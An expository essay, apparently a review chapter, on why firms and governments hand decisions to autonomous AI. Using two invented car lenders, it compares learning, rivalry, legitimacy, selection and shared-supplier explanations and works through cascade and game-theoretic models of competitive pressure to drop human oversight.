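# Imitation and Competitive Pressure in the Adoption of Autonomous AI Decision-Making

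## What it means to hand a decision to AI, and how rivals can influence the choice

An organization hands a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) when it lets a computer system settle a matter that an employee used to settle, such as whether to grant a loan or what price to charge. This gives the system decision authority, which is the power to settle a matter without another's approval. An advisory role is weaker because the recipient can ignore the advice. Firms and governments seldom weigh this choice in isolation, because they have competitors or adversaries and can usually see at least part of what those rivals are doing.

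Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies which keep strict human oversight would probably fall well behind companies willing to cede control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Their argument is based on incentives, and it is hard to determine empirically whether organizations actually behave this way, partly because AI can spread among rivals for reasons unrelated to competition.

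Alder and Birch are two invented companies that lend money for cars in the same city. At both, a loan officer reads every application and says yes or no. Birch then starts approving loans by machine, and two years later Alder does too. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Machines and people did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the gain must have come from the harder ones. The overall result is an example of outperformance, which means that AI gets better measured results than people, or than people working with AI, on the outcome the organization counts.

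### From advice to no human at all

Alder could give software any role in lending, from a minor part to complete control. The last column of the table shows what would happen on a day when no loan officer came to work.

| Arrangement | What happens to an application | With no officer at work |
|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | An officer decides, and may consult a score or summary from the software | No loans go out |
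| Human in the loop | The software reaches a decision, which takes effect only once an officer approves it | No loans go out |
| Human on the loop | The software approves and pays out by itself while an officer watches and can stop it | Loans go out unwatched |
| No human | The software approves and pays out, and nobody watches | Loans go out as usual |

The biggest change is between the second row and the third. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a person in the loop as a gate, because no decision can be made without them, and a person on the loop as a switch, because they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. An older scale of automation treats this change as just one more step. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. An Alder officer might hardly notice the difference on her screen,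 but at level 6 a loan goes through if she is away from her desk during the veto period.

Being on the loop can mean several things. An officer may watch approvals live and block a bad one. She may read the logs every Friday and adjust the settings, which doesn't change loans already made. Or she may set limits in advance, such as barring the software from lending more than $40,000. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may remain workable for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps and act on other systems) even where the agents work too fast and at too large a scale for the other two. They add that one person can hold several of these roles at once. An officer might approve large loans one by one and only monitor small ones, so it makes more sense to ask which decisions Alder has handed over than whether Alder as a whole has handed over control.

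The lower boundary is also blurred. In a 2012 report on robotic weapons, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because it considered the supervision too limited to matter.

A person in the loop may also decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior learns enough to judge a proposal with probability *E*, and her subordinate learns enough to make a good one with probability *e*. When the superior is informed, she decides. When she is not, she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, since choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. Software can take the subordinate's place. If an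 Alder officer has time to study one file in ten, and the software has a usable recommendation for 95% of files, the software in effect settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of them, even though an officer signs every one.

The officer in this model is overloaded but behaving sensibly. Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates with interests of their own, but *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction to AI, in which a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. This may get worse over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on automation research to argue that people who face repeated approval prompts stop reading closely, and that long reliance on a system erodes the skills they would need to catch its mistakes.

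### Using AI heavily while people still decide

An organization can buy more AI, or better AI, without handing decisions to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It ranks agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow task.

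Suppose Alder uses AI to read payslips, detect forged documents, score applicants and draft letters, while an officer still decides every loan. Birch has only one crude model, but it approves loans under $5,000 without human review. Alder uses far more AI, but Birch has given AI more authority. Ranking the two by AI use or spending would therefore give the wrong order for how much control each has handed over.

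In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" and gave growing confidence in the systems as the reason, without mentioning competitors.

### Five reasons why both lenders may end up automated

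Alder's managers may have followed Birch because they took its move as evidence that the software works. They would reason that Birch has presumably tested it and would not risk its own money on something that fails. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) calls this the learning motive: a firm treats its rivals' adoption as a clue to how productive a technology is. Birch's example would become nearly irrelevant once Alder had good evidence of its own, such as a well-run trial on its own customers.

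The competitive motive would remain after such a trial. Birch now answers applicants in two minutes, while Alder takes two days. Borrowers with good credit accept the first decent offer, so Alder gets whoever is left. Birch's move has made holding back worse for Alder, whatever Alder believes about the software. Alder might even think the software judges borrowers slightly worse than its own officers do, and adopt it anyway for the speed. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divide theories of business imitation the same way, into those based on information and those based on rivalry.

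Alder may also adopt AI for the sake of appearances. Its investors have read about Birch and keep asking what Alder is doing with AI. Its directors are unsure what works, and copying a prominent rival at least looks responsible. Sociologists call the resulting similarity among organizations mimetic isomorphism. *Competition or Imitation?*, by Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, contrasts this search for legitimacy with competition, which in the ecological theory of organizations leads them to become different from one another. A lender that mainly wants to look modern may stop at ceremonial adoption, announcing an AI lending platform while its officers go on deciding as before.

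Automation could also spread without anyone at Alder changing their mind. Alder keeps its officers, loses customers, and closes, and a new automated lender takes over its premises. Anyone who surveys the city's lenders now finds only automated ones, although no firm copied another. This is selection. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) illustrates it with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and they look far-sighted even though they chose it by luck.

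Finally, Alder may have automated for reasons unrelated to Birch. For example, a supplier might halve the price of its lending model, and both companies might calculate that it is now worth buying. Alder would then have automated even if Birch had never existed. A common cause like this is quite plausible when lenders share suppliers. Upstart (2026), which sells AI lending models, reports that more than 100 banks and credit unions use them, and that over 90% of the loans involve no human intervention on Upstart's side. An improvement at one such company could reach many lenders at once.

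The distinction affects what would change Alder's decision. If Alder was learning from Birch, better public testing would change it. If Alder feared losing customers, a test result would have little effect, but a rule that also bound Birch might let both keep their officers. If both were responding to a common cause, a promise by Birch to hold back would not change Alder's choice.

### Why adoption data cannot tell these reasons apart

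Suppose a researcher studies records from hundreds of cities and finds that lenders nearly always automate when their local rivals do. All five explanations predict this pattern, so the pattern alone cannot show which is correct. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the difficulty to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether one moves the other or both respond to something else.

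The algebra is short. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analyses a model in which each member of a group responds both to the group's average behaviour and to its own circumstances. In a simplified version for lenders, let *m* be the share of a city's lenders that automate, *z* the size of a price cut that reaches all of them, *γ* the direct effect of the cut, and *β* the influence of other lenders' behaviour. Then

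*m* = *βm* + *γz*, which gives *m* = *γz* / (1 − *β*).

Suppose a price cut raises the automated share by 20 percentage points. Lenders may ignore one another (*β* = 0), so that the cut caused the whole rise directly, or the direct effect may have been only 10 points, which mutual influence (*β* = 0.5) doubled. Both explanations give the same *m* in every city, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Even if a researcher learned *β*, that one number would still combine the effects of learning, competition and the wish to look modern.

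Knowing which lender moved first does not show that it influenced the other. The cheaper model may have reached Alder and Birch on the same day, but old computer systems may have delayed Alder by two years. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that even when one party's behaviour predicts another's better than the reverse, the asymmetry does not establish which way influence ran. Homophily, the tendency of similar parties to form ties, is a further problem, because lenders that watch each other closely are likely to resemble each other already. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily from a shared environment, which affects connected parties alike. A researcher could try to adjust for both, but would need to have measured every similarity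 that matters.

Researchers can isolate the influence of rivals by changing only what a firm knows about them. Cullen and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of the firms in an Italian survey how many of their competitors had already adopted advanced technologies. Price cuts and similarities between firms affect both halves equally, so a difference in their later answers must come from the information. The design measures firms' plans rather than their actions, and random assignment alone does not separate learning from fear of falling behind. The study also concerns whether firms use the technology at all, which is quite different from whether they let it make decisions.

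### What would show that human control is hard to sustain

If Alder automates because its directors think the software is better and are glad to hand over the work, human control has ended, but this doesn't show that control is hard to keep, because Alder didn't want to keep it. Evidence of that difficulty has to come from organizations that wanted to keep people in control and then either gave up that control or fell behind rivals because they kept it. Ideally, their intention would be on record from before the pressure began, for example in a policy that an officer decides every loan.

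A lender has also given up human approval if the policy survives but its officers approve everything unread. This is hard to detect, because officers who almost never override the software, meaning replace its decision with their own, may have stopped looking, or they may have looked and agreed. It is also hard to tell why a lender loses ground. One that keeps human approval may also have old branches and poor management, and those could be what ruins it. Luck matters too, as Alchian warned, since some firms will survive or fail whatever they do.

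Organizations that face strong automated rivals, keep their people in charge and do no worse for it would be evidence against the claim. Khoei notes in a paper on loan underwriting that some lenders still rely mainly on human decisions despite the measured advantages of automation. That counts somewhat against the strongest version of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, but selection can take years, and these lenders may have found that their underwriters are worth the money.

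No single kind of evidence covers the whole test. Formal models can show that certain conditions would force a reluctant Alder to follow Birch, but not that those conditions hold in any actual market. Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect. Those that compare AI alone with AI under human review measure how much a firm would gain by dropping the review, but they provide little evidence about which firms would drop it. Few experiments last long enough for firms to go under, so evidence of that has to come from markets where machines have made decisions for years, such as financial trading. In those markets, however, cheaper computing reached every firm at once, which makes its effects hard to separate from those of pressure from rivals.

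Researchers can use surveys to ask managers directly about authority and motives, but managers may describe rubber-stamping the AI's decisions as human control, or not realize they are imitating a rival. Governments and armed forces provide cases where the pressure comes from security instead of profit, but these cases are few, much of the record is secret, and officials who want a larger budget have reason to exaggerate what a rival is doing. Laws that require human control are easy to read and can bind both Alder and Birch, which weakens the competitive motive between them. These laws establish who holds formal authority, but someone still has to check whether the officer reads the file.

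## Theories of why organizations copy one another

### Diffusion and the S-shaped curve

Theories of imitation predate AI, and some of the earliest good data came from farms. Hybrid corn yielded more than the seed American farmers saved from their own harvests, but some regions adopted it years after others. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each region, then compared when the curves started, how steeply they rose and where they levelled off. Differences in profit explained much of the variation. Seed companies started with the markets where they expected the most profit, and farmers switched faster where hybrid seed added more to their earnings. By the same logic, the lenders with the most to gain from automated decisions would automate first, with or without a rival's example.

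The sociologist Everett Rogers put more weight on how people see an innovation. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962 and later editions), he lists five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads: relative advantage over what it replaces, compatibility with existing habits and values, complexity, trialability (whether people can test it on a small scale) and observability (whether others can see the results). An AI adviser does well on most of these. Alder, the lender that still relies on loan officers, can give one to three officers for a month and then withdraw it. Decision authority is harder to try out, because ending the trial does not recover a loan that the software paid out by mistake. It is also harder to observe, since customers of Alder's automated rival Birch see a fast answer but not whether anyone signed it. Rogers's list therefore suggests that advice should spread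 well before authority. Reis and Pinheiro Junior (2025), in an essay that applies Rogers to AI, ask but do not answer whether public-facing chatbots spread faster because they are visible, and whether complex systems such as predictive policing meet resistance even under a mandate.

*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Frank Bass, 1969) gives imitation its own parameter. If *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, the rest adopt at a rate of *p* + *qF*, where *p* covers people who would adopt anyway and *q* is the influence of existing adopters. The share adopting per year is therefore (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*). If *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4 for a group of lenders, they adopt at a rate of about 2% a year at the start. Once half have adopted, the rate among the holdouts is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 22% a year, which is 11% of all lenders. Growth then slows because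 fewer holdouts remain, producing an S-shaped curve that is steepest after about seven years. If *q* were zero, adoption would be fastest at the start and slow down from then on.

Lenders who never look at one another can still produce an S-shaped adoption curve, so the curve alone does not prove imitation. Suppose that the value of lending software varies from lender to lender, following a bell curve with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000. The price starts at $80,000 and falls by $10,000 a year, and each lender buys once the price drops to what the software is worth to it. The share of lenders using the software in successive years is then 2%, 9%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 91% and 98%. The share of remaining non-users who buy each year climbs from 7% to 75%. A researcher who fitted the Bass model to these figures would attribute that climb to *q*, the imitation coefficient, and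 report strong imitation.

Selection can produce the same adoption curve as imitation. If automated lenders' business grows faster than everyone else's by a constant rate *s*, their market share *F* grows at *sF*(1 − *F*) a year. This is the Bass equation with *p* = 0 and *q* = *s*, although no lender has copied another. A fitted *q* therefore shows only that the rate of adoption among holdouts rose as others adopted.

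### Information cascades

Griliches's explanation works best when adopters can judge the profit for themselves. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) examines what sensible people do when they know only a little and can see what others have done, but not what others know. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow their predecessors regardless of their own information.

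Suppose Birch, Alder and a third lender, Cedar, decide in that order whether to adopt the same software. Before any trials, the software is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each lender runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier lenders' decisions but not their trial results, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Say the software really is worth adopting. Birch has nobody to watch, so it follows its trial. Alder can work out Birch's result from its decision. If Alder's own trial agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. After these two decisions the possibilities are:

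- Both adopt, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595.
- Both reject, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.
- They split, with probability 0.21.

If Birch and Alder both adopted, Cedar should adopt even if its own trial went badly. Two adoptions are about three times as likely when the software is good as when it is bad (0.595 against 0.195), while a bad trial is only 2.3 times as likely when the software is bad as when it is good, so Cedar should still put the chance that the software is good at about 57%. Because Cedar would have adopted whatever its trial showed, the fourth lender learns nothing new from its decision and is in the same position as Cedar, as is every later lender. If only one of Birch and Alder adopted, their decisions cancel out and Cedar decides as if it were first.

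The odds are the same each time the process restarts, so the share of cascades that end up wrong is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about a quarter. Adding lenders doesn't lower that share. If eleven lenders had pooled their trial results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. An Alder director who argues that forty lenders can't all be mistaken may be relying on two trials. When the first lender is slightly better informed than the rest, the others all copy it immediately, so the whole industry relies on one trial. This is quite plausible with AI, because the company with the most technical skill has good reason to move early.

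A cascade is easy to break because it contains so little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public test result, even one slightly less reliable than a lender's own trial, can be enough to make the next lender consult its own trial again, however many lenders have already adopted. A cascade can also break when a late decision-maker has unusually good information or when lenders suspect that circumstances have changed. If private trials are right 75% of the time, the thousandth decision-maker finds a correct cascade under way 81% of the time when no results become public, and 98% of the time when about ten do.

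Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that hybrid corn may have spread partly through cascades. They cite interviews with Iowa farmers, who had planted the seed an average of nine years after hearing of it and most often gave their neighbours' adoption as the reason for planting. This doesn't refute Griliches, since farmers may watch their neighbours to learn what is profitable. In a New Mexico village, hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Software that lowers default rates could similarly prove bad at something its buyers had not measured.

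The model fits some AI decisions better than others. It assumes that lenders see only their rivals' choices, not the results, but loan losses may eventually appear in published accounts. It also assumes a yes-or-no choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people choose from a continuous range, behaviour generally converges on the right answer, because each choice reveals more. Birch's rule that software may approve loans under $5,000 is informative in this way, and raising the limit to $20,000 would be more so. Rivals who hear only that Birch "uses AI" don't learn the limit, so they may be especially likely to make mistakes when copying how much authority to give the software. Later research is less negative than the original example. In a review of thirty years of work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) conclude that watching others can pool information efficiently,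 but can also mislead people or stop them learning altogether.

### Copying for legitimacy

Managers in a cascade want to know whether the software works. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), start from organizations that grow alike without becoming more efficient. They argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force behind this. They describe three pressures:

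- **Coercive pressure** comes from the law, from parties an organization depends on, and from wider social expectations. A regulator might demand a named human reviewer for every refused loan.
- **Mimetic pressure** comes from uncertainty, as when Alder's unsure directors copy a prominent rival.
- **Normative pressure** comes from professions. Risk officers who took the same courses bring the same ideas of good practice to every employer.

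These pressures can conflict. Regulators and risk officers may want a person to decide, while the prominent lenders that Alder copies are removing their human decision-makers.

In a retrospective lecture with the same title, Powell (2023) set out when the theory applies. Fierce competition in which performance decides who survives is enough to make organizations in the same niche alike. Mimetic pressure matters where competition is weaker and success is ambiguous or unpredictable. Car lenders can count defaults, so on Powell's account they should copy for appearances less than welfare agencies or personnel departments, where people may argue for years about whether a decision was good.

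*Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) examines how American cities replaced political patronage with civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where states required the reform, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere, a city's characteristics predicted early adoption but became poor predictors of later adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters had responded to their own needs, while later ones adopted the rules because a proper city was by then expected to have them.

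However, a cascade would produce much the same pattern as copying for respectability, because late adopters in a cascade also ignore their own circumstances, believing that earlier adopters knew something. If small lenders with no obvious use for automated decision-making begin to buy it, that will show that something other than need is at work, but not whether they are seeking respectability or have drawn a mistaken inference from earlier adoptions.

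Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations gain legitimacy by adopting techniques that society regards as rational. These techniques make an organization look modern and protect it from accusations of negligence, whether or not they help. In one of their examples, a company benefits from having economic forecasts "though no one may read, understand, or believe them", because the forecasts reassure investors and give managers an excuse if the plan fails. An organization that adopts techniques for legitimacy then keeps its official structure separate from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Its staff solve practical problems informally, often in good faith.

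Their argument implies that the ceremonial part will be whichever part outsiders ask for. If Alder's investors want AI, the lending model may be for show. If its regulator wants human judgment, an officer may sign decisions that the software makes. Both can happen in one company, since Meyer and Rowan expect organizations that face inconsistent demands to adopt incompatible elements. Alder could show investors an AI strategy and regulators a review team, and neither group could tell from what it was shown whether the software or an officer decides on loans.

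Meyer and Rowan also predict that such organizations will avoid close inspection, since it might expose the gap. Researchers can look for this in the records a lender keeps. A lender that relies on its officers' judgment has reason to record how long they spend on each file, how often they override the software and whether those overrides turn out well, while a lender that keeps the officers for show has reason not to. Missing records don't prove that a check is ceremonial, because collecting them costs money, but they are suspicious if the company tracks its software in detail and doesn't track its reviewers at all.

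### Following the expert or matching the rival

Lieberman and Asaba divide imitation into information-based and rivalry-based types. Cascades and copying for legitimacy are both information-based, since in each case a firm follows organizations that seem to know better. In rivalry-based imitation, a firm copies a competitor to keep level with it or to avoid more damaging competition. Firms tend to follow whoever seems best informed when the future is very uncertain, and to match their direct competitors when it is clearer.

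The two kinds of imitation should therefore have different targets. If Alder wants information, it may copy a large bank in another country, or an insurer with a similar problem. If it wants to avoid falling behind its rivals, it will watch Birch, which competes for the same borrowers, and may ignore a foreign bank with far better software. The distinction also affects how stable adoption is. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on payoffs gets stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade is as fragile after a thousand adoptions as after ten.

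Managers may also copy others to protect their own careers. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention work by Scharfstein and Stein, who show that a manager may imitate an earlier manager to seem capable. An Alder executive who keeps human approval while everyone else automates will look foolish if Alder loses money, but nobody will stand out if the whole industry automates and loses money. This motive is easy to confuse with fear of competition from Birch, but it could push Alder towards automation even if Birch were taking none of its customers.

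*Reconceptualizing imitation* (2023), a review of management research, questions the common assumptions that copying is easy, that mainly weak firms do it, and that uncertainty encourages it. The first assumption matters most for decision authority, because copying another firm's use of AI is much easier than copying the conditions that make handing over authority sensible. Alder can buy the same software as Birch within a week, but it may lack the loan records, engineers and monitoring that let Birch leave the software unattended.

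### Growing alike through shared suppliers

In all of these theories, somebody decides to copy. Endacott and Leonardi argue in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism* that AI can make organizations alike without such a decision. A supplier trains its system on data pooled from many customers and tunes it to choose whatever is most likely to work across all of them. An organization that lets the system decide therefore ends up with practices suited to the average customer. The organization may not realize this, because it cannot see the pooled data or the criteria the system has learned.

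As more people accept the phrases their email software suggests, their emails become more alike. A person who types "I hope" may be about to add that the recipient is staying safe, but the software offers the phrase that most users would choose. Similarly, if two lenders rent the same model, they may begin to refuse the same applicants, including some whom an experienced loan officer at one of them would have approved because she knew the local employer.

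Endacott and Leonardi illustrate their theory with an example from their research on scheduling software, but they don't measure whether organizations have converged. Suppliers can also tailor a system to each client, which would reduce convergence. *Algorithmic isomorphism* goes further, describing a process in which deep learning algorithms, rather than people, determine an organization's form. That seems premature for companies where managers still choose which decisions to automate, though it fairly describes the direction Endacott and Leonardi have in mind.

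Shared supply better explains why decisions become similar after organizations hand them over than why organizations hand them over. But a shared supplier can also cause the handover. If it changed its default setting from "ask before paying out" to "pay out unless stopped", one update could move a hundred lenders from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and to an outsider this would look like imitation.

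### What each theory predicts for AI decisions

| Explanation | Who hands over decisions first | Does measured performance matter? | Do failures reverse adoption? | Which part is likely to be ceremonial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Organizations with the most to gain | Yes, in each organization | Yes, where the losses exceed the gains | Neither |
| Information cascade | The best informed, or whoever happens to be first | Only the first few trials, until results become public | Yes, and quickly, once others hear of them | Neither |
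| Legitimacy | Organizations with a real need, followed by those without one | Less than reputation does | Seldom, while the practice stays respectable | Whichever outsiders demand |
| Rivalry | A competitor that wants an advantage | Yes, if it wins customers | Only if the rival loses its advantage | The human check, if outsiders require it but it slows the firm down |
| Shared supplier | The supplier's early customers | Mostly the average across customers | Only if customers leave or the supplier changes its product | Neither in particular |

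The theories differ most in what they predict after a failure. Suppose Birch's software approves thousands of bad loans and newspapers report it. If the other lenders were in a cascade, many should return to their own evidence, and some should bring back their loan officers. Lenders that automated to keep up with Birch would feel less pressure only if Birch became a weaker competitor. If it absorbed the loss and still answered applicants in two minutes, they would have little reason to slow down.

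If Meyer and Rowan are right, lenders that automated for legitimacy might respond by adding a review committee or a second signature. This would look like a reversal without being one, and it would restore confidence whether or not anyone read the files. Institutional theory explains less about when organizations abandon a practice altogether. Powell says that if he were reviewing the 1983 paper today, one of his criticisms would be that it lacks an equivalent theory of how institutions break down.

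The theories also have different implications for what happens if autonomous AI is shown to outperform human decision-makers. If organizations act on profit or rivalry, that proof makes human control harder to keep. It adds little pressure if they already automate for appearances, or if they need to show that a human makes the decisions.

### Inferring copying from similarity

The main criticism of institutional research is that researchers often see organizations becoming alike and conclude that they copied one another. Mizruchi and Fein, in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (1999), examined how researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's paper. They found that mimetic pressure received much more attention than coercive or normative pressure, and that researchers often measured it in ways that would fit the other two just as well. If forty lenders adopt the same review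 procedure, they may have copied a leader, obeyed a regulator, hired from the same business schools, or simply found a procedure that works.

Defenders reply that the better studies test more than similarity. Tolbert and Zucker looked at whether the reasons for adoption changed over time. Others examine whether an organization responds more to adopters of its own size, in its own region or among its own contacts than to adopters in general. This comparison is an improvement because a national price cut would not obviously produce such a pattern. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. Lenders of the same size in the same region also tend to share costs, customers and suppliers, so Shalizi and Thomas's problem of separating influence from resemblance remains.

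The more convincing reply is to run experiments, as Meyer and Rowan proposed in 1977. They suggested asking banks how much they would lend to organizations that differed only in whether their plans included features such as econometric projections. If banks would lend more to those with projections, that would show that projections bring in resources, without relying on how common they are. A similar experiment could present investors with two versions of Alder with identical accounts, one where officers decide and one where software does, and ask which they would rather fund. That would measure the reward for appearing automated. Finding out whether Alder's managers respond to that reward, or to what they learn about Birch, requires experiments on the managers themselves.

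## Economic models of pressure from rivals

Alder might copy one of Birch's mistakes because it knows too little about the software. Even if Alder knew every relevant fact and reasoned correctly, it could still end up with more automation than either lender wanted. Economists study this second possibility using game theory, in which they work out what each party will do when its results depend on everyone's choices.

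### Three games between two lenders

Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, each earn $10 million a year while their officers approve every loan. Letting software approve loans without an officer adds $2 million a year to a lender's costs, because the system and the extra bad loans cost more than the officers' salaries. It also makes the lender faster, which lets it take $4 million a year in profit from a slower rival. Each cell below lists Alder's yearly profit in millions, then Birch's.

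| | Birch keeps its officers | Birch automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps its officers** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **Alder automates** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to replace their loan officers with an automated system. If Birch keeps its officers, Alder earns $12 million by automating and $10 million by holding back. If Birch automates, Alder earns $8 million by automating and $6 million by holding back. Alder should automate either way, and so should Birch, which leaves each with $8 million instead of the $10 million they would earn if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help unless someone could enforce it, because each lender would gain $2 million by breaking it.

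A change in costs produces a different game. Suppose a lender that automates alone must build its own system at an added cost of $5 million, while two automated lenders can share a supplier and pay $2 million each. Automating alone now earns 10 − 5 + 4, or $9 million, so neither lender wants to go first. But a lone holdout still earns only $6 million, so each lender would follow if the other automated. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes: both lenders keep their officers, or both automate. A promise to hold back would now be enough to keep both from automating, because neither lender would gain by breaking it. But a false rumour that Birch had automated could push Alder into automating, and Birch would then have to follow.

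Finally, suppose that speed attracts only impatient borrowers who now go to an online bank, worth $3 million a year in total, and takes no customers from the other lender. With the added cost back at $2 million, the first lender to automate earns $11 million. If the second follows, they split the new borrowers and earn $9.5 million each, so the second does better to keep its officers and earn $10 million. Only one lender in this city gains by automating, and the human-run one can survive beside it indefinitely.

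| Alder's profit ($ million) | Neither automates | Only Alder does | Only Birch does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Coordination game | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Room for one | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9.5 |

In the coordination game, Alder loses $1 million by automating if Birch does not automate, but gains $2 million if Birch does. Choices that become more attractive as others make them are strategic complements. Where there is room for only one, Alder gains $1 million by automating if Birch does not, but loses $0.5 million if Birch does, so the choices are strategic substitutes. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder gains $2 million from automating whatever Birch does. Telling Alder about Birch's plans in an experiment would therefore not change its decision, even though automation pays only because it takes customers from a rival.

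Which game-theoretic model fits an industry depends on several conditions. One is whether a faster or cheaper firm takes customers from its rivals or finds new ones. Another is whether adoption gets easier as it spreads, for example because suppliers appear, regulators grow used to the practice or customers stop objecting. A third is whether AI exploits a limited opportunity, such as a small group of impatient borrowers, that later adopters would have to share.

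People who argue that adoption is inevitable usually take some of these facts for granted. Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026) argues in *Adopt or Be Undercut* that directors have a duty to deliver economic efficiency, and that once peer firms cut their costs with AI, competitive selection gradually forces other firms to adopt it. That is plausible where rivals' savings hurt the firms that hold out. In a city with room for only one automated lender, the same duty would lead Alder's directors to keep their officers.

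### Buying speed to keep up

Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011), in *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, model financial institutions that decide whether to pay for very fast computers and market connections. Each institution has its own reasons to trade, such as its tax position, so a trade can benefit both sides. A fast institution always finds someone to trade with, while a slow one succeeds only with probability *ρ*. This part of the advantage benefits society because it allows more worthwhile trades. But a fast institution also sees news about an asset before slow ones do. Dealers raise their prices because a buyer may already have seen the news, and since they cannot tell which institutions are fast, slow ones pay the higher prices too.

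This can become a trap, as in one of the paper's numerical examples, where slow institutions find a partner 90% of the time. The paper's formulas give each institution an expected gain of 0.81 per market when everyone is slow. The first to become fast would gain 1. If everyone became fast, each would gain only 0.45, even before paying for the technology, because worse prices would prevent many worthwhile trades. Anyone who stayed slow would then be priced out and gain nothing. The advantage of being fast therefore grows from 0.19 when everyone else is slow to 0.45 when everyone else is fast.

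Now suppose speed costs 2 and the largest institutions trade in ten markets. The first of them to buy speed would gain only 1.9 from it, so nobody buys it. Once all the others are fast, a large institution would lose 4.5 by staying slow, and even the smallest, which trade in about eight markets, would lose about 3.7. Everyone staying slow and everyone becoming fast are both stable outcomes. A later version, *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2013), describes "investment waves", in which institutions buy speed "just to keep up with the others".

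Speed is a strategic complement, meaning that one institution's investment in it gives others more reason to invest, only when many institutions are already fast and slow institutions find a trading partner more than half the time. Prices are then so unfavourable that fast institutions trade only when their news agrees with their own reasons for trading, which happens half the time. Slow institutions trade more often, so a further worsening of prices hurts them more and makes speed relatively more attractive. If slow institutions seldom find partners, worse prices mainly hurt the fast ones, and each new fast institution gives the others less reason to invest.

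Institutions can overinvest even when one institution's investment in speed does not make speed more valuable to the others, because each ignores how its investment worsens the prices other traders get. In another example, slow institutions find a partner 30% of the time and speed costs 1.6. Every institution buys it, although their total gains would be highest if about 56% did. The cost is the same for all, so large institutions can spread it over more trades and have more reason to invest. Small ones may stay slow and eventually stop trading, so the model includes selection as well as competitive pressure.

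Biais and colleagues recommend a tax on investment in speed, set to reflect the harm to others, rather than a ban. In the published version of their paper (2015), they find that welfare is highest when fast and slow traders share one market under such a tax. In conference slides (2012), they warn that fast traders would move to a tax haven if only one country imposed the tax, so it would need wide coverage.

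### Layoffs that shrink everyone's market

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Identical firms choose at the same time how many of their tasks to automate. In the paper's illustrative example, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does the task for $30, so the firm saves $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales.

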